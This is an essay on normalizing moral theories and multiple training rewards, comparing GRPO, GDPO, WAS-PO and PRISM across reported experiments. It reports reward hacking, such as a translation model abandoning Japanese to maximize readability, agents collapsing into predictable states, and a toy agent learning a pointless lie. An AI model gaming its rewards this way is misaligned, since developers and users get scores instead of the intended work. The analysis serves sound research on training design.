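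That conclusion is hard to accept because the result depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both two-level values doesn't change that theory on an interval scale, but it changes the totals to 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. Choiceworthiness, unlike admission rates, usually has no real zero. If the robot's predictions are poor, it would do better to treat the values themselves as uncertain and keep one set of credences for the whole decision.

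### Planning and language models

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a common scale. It ranks theories, allowing ties, and judges each policy in retrospect from each of its possible outcomes. There is an objection to a policy if, according to some theory, another policy led to a better outcome and could have been expected to. The planner picks the policy with the lowest probability-weighted count of objections. It compares values only within each theory, so units don't matter, but missing a tiny improvement counts as much against a policy as missing a huge one.

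Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. With their interests ranked equally, the planner chose theft, which improved Hal's expected utility by about 1.3 and worsened Carla's by 1.1. Adding an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank raised the complaint score from 0.109 to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. When Carla's interests ranked first, Hal had to wait. The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and they recommend the method for small problems because they expect the computation it needs to grow exponentially with problem size.

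Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) ran an early test with language models in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They trained one model each on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics examples, gave the three equal weight, and divided their scores by the standard deviation over the available options. The combination answered 82.3% of commonsense morality questions correctly, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. That is weak evidence for MEC in particular, since a simple majority vote among three such models would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent. Three philosophy PhD students also judged the combination's rankings of 16 pairs of actions and agreed with 14, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense judgments. With two options, as in these pairs, a narrow rule like this one is equivalent to a majority vote. Takeshita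 and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas, where the choice of scale would matter most.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined several language models' judgments of moral dilemmas into a consensus and moved dissenting models closer to it. The paper compared this method only with averaging. Agreement among models is also a poor test of whether they weigh moral theories well.

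### What small environments can show

A toy problem can prove that a method can fail, even if the problem is unrealistic. One grid is enough to show that Q-learning can produce a pointless lie, and one fork is enough to show that variance voting may never settle. But these experiments give almost no information about how often such failures would occur in a large system.

These experiments also can't establish that an agent's choices are morally good, because the designers wrote the values. Knoks and Slavkovik make this point about an earlier problem, Cake or Death, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or kill them. It learns to ask first and then do whatever earns the reward. The agent has learned only to maximize a reward function that sometimes makes killing right, even though its policy looks sensible. In the trolley problems, switching has a value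 of −1 under the deontological theory because Ecoffet and Lehman chose that number. Variance voting removes the effect of the choice of unit, but the relative sizes of −1 for switching and −4 for pushing still affect the outcome.

The differences between methods in the trolley results are also less clear-cut than they look. Each result comes from a single training run, and where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the map that they judged closest to equilibrium. Nash voting on two double problems in a row was so unstable that they couldn't tell whether an equilibrium existed. In real tasks, unlike in the grids, the agent would also have to recognize that someone was being harmed before it could use any theory to assign the harm a value.

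## Combining several rewards when training language models

The scaling problem in the trolley grids also comes up when developers train large language models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a program that, for instance, checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers often want correct answers that are also short or in a certain format, so they use several rewards and have to put them on one scale.

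Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common training method. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The advantages are z-scores, so this is variance normalization with the sampled responses as the options. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then standardize the total.

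### Adding first

Adding the rewards before normalizing them gives the most influence to the reward with the largest spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

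Here is a made-up group of four responses, with 1 point for a correct answer and up to 10 for style.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Advantage if added first | Correctness, standardized | Style, standardized | Sum of standardized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −1.07 | −0.07 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.53 | −1.53 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 1.51 | −1 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

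If the rewards are added first, training favours D, a stylish wrong answer, and treats A and C alike, although A is correct and C is not. If each reward is standardized first, B ranks highest.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all, which gave it a near-perfect readability score. An AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers standardized each reward separately, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

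### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same fix four months later. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), has four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to a prompt and score each one on every reward.
2. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Multiply each standardized reward by its weight and add the results.
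4. Standardize these totals over the whole batch of prompts.

The last step stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Some training runs without it failed to converge. The step uses the same divisor for the whole batch, so it doesn't change the balance between rewards.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method differently from Ichihara and colleagues, pointing out that GRPO erases differences between groups. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two responses per group. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although the better response in the second group scores higher on both rewards. GDPO gives the second group advantages twice as large, so a prompt on which the rewards agree has a stronger effect on training.

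One of Liu and colleagues' examples is wrong, though. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it also gives zero, because the second reward is 1 minus the first and the standardized values cancel exactly. Zero is the right result, since nothing favours either reward.

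### Results and replications

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding. The tool-calling models had to choose the right software functions and follow a set format. In the other two tasks, responses were supposed to stay under 4,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other goal, GRPO | Other goal, GDPO |
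|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% in correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% in correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
| CodeContests | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.2% of tests passed | 65.8% | 14.2% too long | 14.3% |

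The AIME gains are smaller than they look, because GDPO mostly avoided losses that GRPO caused. The two models had already scored 29.8% and 55.4% before this training. They improved by becoming briefer, as over 85% of their AIME responses had originally been too long. On some easier benchmarks, GRPO was slightly ahead.

Other groups have had mixed results. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Ban, Xie and colleagues used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards, for following the prompt and for looking good. Both scores rose, by 10.5% and 3.5% respectively, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues trained three small models to answer science questions. GDPO beat GRPO by 3.5 points on one model, tied on another and lost by 0.7 points on the third.

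Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, ran their own comparison of GDPO and GRPO on tool calling. With three rewards, GDPO reached a higher training reward and scored higher on new prompts (0.446 against 0.397), although GRPO's scores varied a lot between runs. With two or four rewards, GRPO did as well as GDPO or slightly better on new prompts.

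The worst result comes from drug design, where a model has to improve some properties of a molecule without spoiling others. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) started with a model that succeeded 33.7% of the time. Training with GRPO on the average of the rewards reduced this to 24.2%, and GDPO with a plain sum reduced it to 9.5%. Replacing the sum with a formula that emphasizes the worst property raised GDPO to 37.3%, and GRPO with a geometric mean reached 39.7%. A molecule that fails on one property is useless however good the rest are, so adding these rewards was the wrong way to combine them, however they were scaled.

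Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports four failed runs of a separately developed method that standardizes rewards individually before adding them. None beat a single combined reward that counted good search behaviour only if the answer was right. This is weak evidence, because one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. Still, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) seems to overstate the case for GDPO by calling it essential whenever rewards have very different scales.

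### Rewards in the place of theories

GDPO's formula is the one for variance voting under moral uncertainty, with different labels:

| Moral uncertainty | Training with several rewards |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Reward |
| Credence in the theory | Weight on the reward |
| Available option | Sampled response |
| Narrow normalization | Scaling within each prompt's group of responses |
| Broad normalization | Scaling over a batch or a whole dataset |

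GDPO is therefore a narrow rule. It shifts probabilities gradually instead of picking the top option, but it sets the exchange rate between rewards with the same arithmetic. If narrow rules have faults because of that arithmetic, GDPO should have them too.

### Small differences made large

A narrow rule stretches trivial and important differences to the same size. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the length reward for any response with some accuracy lay between 0.61 and about 0.76. If all four responses to a prompt had some accuracy, GDPO stretched the small differences in length reward until they had the same spread as any other reward. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that this wastes some of the training on noise, but they haven't tested it.

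GRPO also has a version of this fault. A small reward has little effect while a larger one varies, but it becomes the only training signal when the larger one is constant. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a model that earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers, plus an adjustment of at most 0.05. If all the answers agree, the model learns only from the adjustment, even when the shared answer is wrong.

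Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how bad this can get. Wang trained language models to complete household tasks in a text environment, with a reward of 10 for success and a much smaller one for predicting what they would observe next. Write the small reward as $\lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is its coefficient. If every attempt in a group fails and nothing else differs much, the advantage is

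$$\frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\text{sd}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\text{sd}(s)}$$

and the coefficient cancels. Wang tried values of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and training collapsed each time. The models learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and their success rate fell to about 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for a model trained without the prediction reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation brought it back to 51.6%.

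Wang also tried standardizing the two rewards separately, as GDPO does. This prevented the collapse, because the small reward's weight is applied after the division and so doesn't cancel. But the success rates in two runs were only 31.2% and 42.2%. Standardizing separately limits how much harm a trivial reward can do on any one prompt, but it lets that reward interfere on every prompt where it varies.

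### Unequal stakes and the 2025 debate

Narrow rules also ignore differences in stakes between decisions. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.55 and safety 0.45. On one prompt, the more helpful of two responses is slightly rude and loses 1 point on safety. On another, the more helpful response explains how to make a poison and loses 100 points. GDPO standardizes both safety gaps to the same size, so it trains the model to give the more helpful response both times. Step 4 can't correct this, because by then the two prompts have identical totals. A scale computed over the whole dataset would keep the second safety gap 100 times as large as the first.

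This follows from the formula, but the experiments described here don't test it. Olaleye and colleagues tried scaling over the batch with no other change to GDPO, and with two rewards the training reward was slightly lower (0.965 against 0.986). But their rewards all lay between 0 and 1, so no prompt had stakes far above the rest. Their batch scale also pools all the responses, so it includes differences between easy and hard prompts that the choice of response can't affect.

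A related debate began in 2025 over whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that doing this separately for each question gives questions different weights. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An improvement on that question then counts for

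$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

times as much as it would without the division. That is 2 when $p$ is one half, 3.3 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 10 when it is 1% or 99%. The easiest and hardest questions get the most weight.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximizing the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving a question. Both averages are highest when the model solves every question, so with a single reward the division mostly affects which questions the model improves on first. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adjust the step size, on the grounds that the variance of a question's rewards indicates how sharply the gradient changes there. In its tests on two sets of mathematics problems, dividing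 helped most in the middle of training. *RAGEN-2* (2026), however, proves that the random error in an update has a lower bound that rises as the reward variance shrinks, so dividing makes updates noisier on prompts whose responses earn nearly the same reward.

The experimental results also conflict. Wang got slightly better results without the division even when there was no prediction reward. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO in the tool-calling task, the 1.5B model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. This was probably because the format reward had a range of 1 point and the correctness reward a range of 6, so without the division, a prompt on which only the format varied had little effect on training. The amplification that ruined Wang's models probably helped here because the small reward was for something worth learning.

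Rewards can conflict, and then no model can get the maximum score on all of them. Dividing each reward separately for every prompt changes which compromise the model ends up with, as well as the order in which it learns. The defence of division as a way to adjust the step size therefore doesn't apply to GDPO's use of it.

### A scale that moves during training

A person choosing between moral theories usually has the options in advance, but a language model generates its own, and these change as it learns. The trolley agents had a mild form of this problem, since their scale depended on which states they visited.

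In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models learned to keep their responses short within about 100 steps. If only one response in a group of 16 is too long after that, GDPO gives it a standardized length reward of −3.9, compared with −1 when half the group is too long. If half the answers are still correct, a point of length reward then counts about twice as much as a point of correctness, even though the developer's weights for the two are still equal.

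The heavier penalty for rare violations may even have been useful. Under GDPO, the longest responses kept getting shorter throughout training, while under GRPO they started growing again after about 400 steps, and the penalty is plausibly part of the reason. But anyone who chose the weights to express a fixed trade-off between brevity and correctness would not get that trade-off.

The collapse Wang described involved a more dangerous feedback loop. As a model moved towards predictable situations, it failed more often. This produced more groups in which only the prediction reward varied, and those groups pushed the model further towards predictable situations. Eventually every group consisted entirely of failures, and removing the division at that point did not restore the model.

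### Correlated rewards

Near-copies of a moral theory split its credence between them, but a developer has to choose to split a reward's weight among its near-copies. Adding a second reward that measures nearly the same thing as the first, with a weight of its own, increases the influence of whatever the two have in common.

In November 2026, Olaleye and colleagues proposed a correction called whitened advantage summation policy optimization (WAS-PO). Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of correlations between the rewards and $w$ the list of weights. WAS-PO standardizes the rewards over the batch and replaces $w$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$. This transforms the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one original reward, and applies the chosen weights to those components. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the weights on the standardized rewards become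 0.97 and 0.26. The second reward loses about half its weight because it overlaps with the first.

The correction can go too far. If the weights are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ larger, the second reward's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second weight turns negative once the correlation passes 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the new weights are 2.94 and −2.01. Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on mathematics problems, where a response earned the format reward only if its answer was also correct. The model learned to avoid the format, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while its accuracy kept rising.

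On tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a training reward nearly 4% higher than GDPO's in all ten paired runs. On new prompts, it did no better than GDPO with three rewards and worse with four (0.486 against 0.516). Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend it for improving accuracy on new prompts. They note that WAS-PO also replaces GDPO's scaling within each prompt with scaling over the batch, and they didn't test the two changes separately with three or four rewards.

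Whether correlated rewards need correcting depends on what the weights mean. If a weight is the value of one point of the original reward, the right target is the weighted sum of the original rewards, and correlation is irrelevant. Olaleye and colleagues assume instead that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't gain influence just because length tends to go with accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, and most developers have probably never had to choose between them.

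### Is standardizing still weighting?

Liang and colleagues objected in July 2026 that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting". This is true, but every rule that sets a scale also weights the rewards implicitly, and so does leaving them unchanged. Theirs is a good objection to the view that GDPO removes the question of how to weight the rewards.

The main argument for PRISM is that combining rewards into any single total forces conflicting rewards to compete within the same update. PRISM instead trains a separate version of the model's behaviour for each reward, plus one that represents failures of every kind. It then mixes these versions' predictions as the model generates text. On science questions, PRISM beat the best rival method by 17.8 points with one small model but by only 0.6 points with Qwen2.5-3B.

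PRISM needs weights too, because someone has to decide how much each version contributes. Liang and colleagues start their derivation from a weighted sum of the rewards, and they train each version on rewards standardized within the group. A user can change the mixture without retraining the model, so a bad choice of weights is easier to fix.

### How rewards differ from theories

The faults also apply to rewards, since they depend only on the arithmetic, but the argument for equal say doesn't, because a weight on a reward isn't a degree of belief. A developer who rewards both correct answers and tidy formatting wants both, rather than being unsure which one matters, and may want formatting to count for very little.

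Rewards are also imperfect measures of what the developer wants, so a model can score well without providing it. The readability score in the translation experiment, for example, unintentionally rewarded English. Giving a reward more influence makes its flaws matter more, so a developer has good reason to limit the influence of a reward that is easy to exploit, even if the quality it is meant to measure is important.

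Some rewards don't have the interval scale that normalization requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so only the rankings they produce are trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality between some responses and mean nothing between others. Standardizing such scores gives them a common spread but doesn't make the gaps between them meaningful.

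Developers often want to prioritize one reward over another instead of balancing them. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model's answers were too long, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, although 12.3% of its responses were now too long.

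A developer can also test which of two scales works better by training the model with each and checking the results on new prompts, but someone torn between Kantianism and utilitarianism has no such test.
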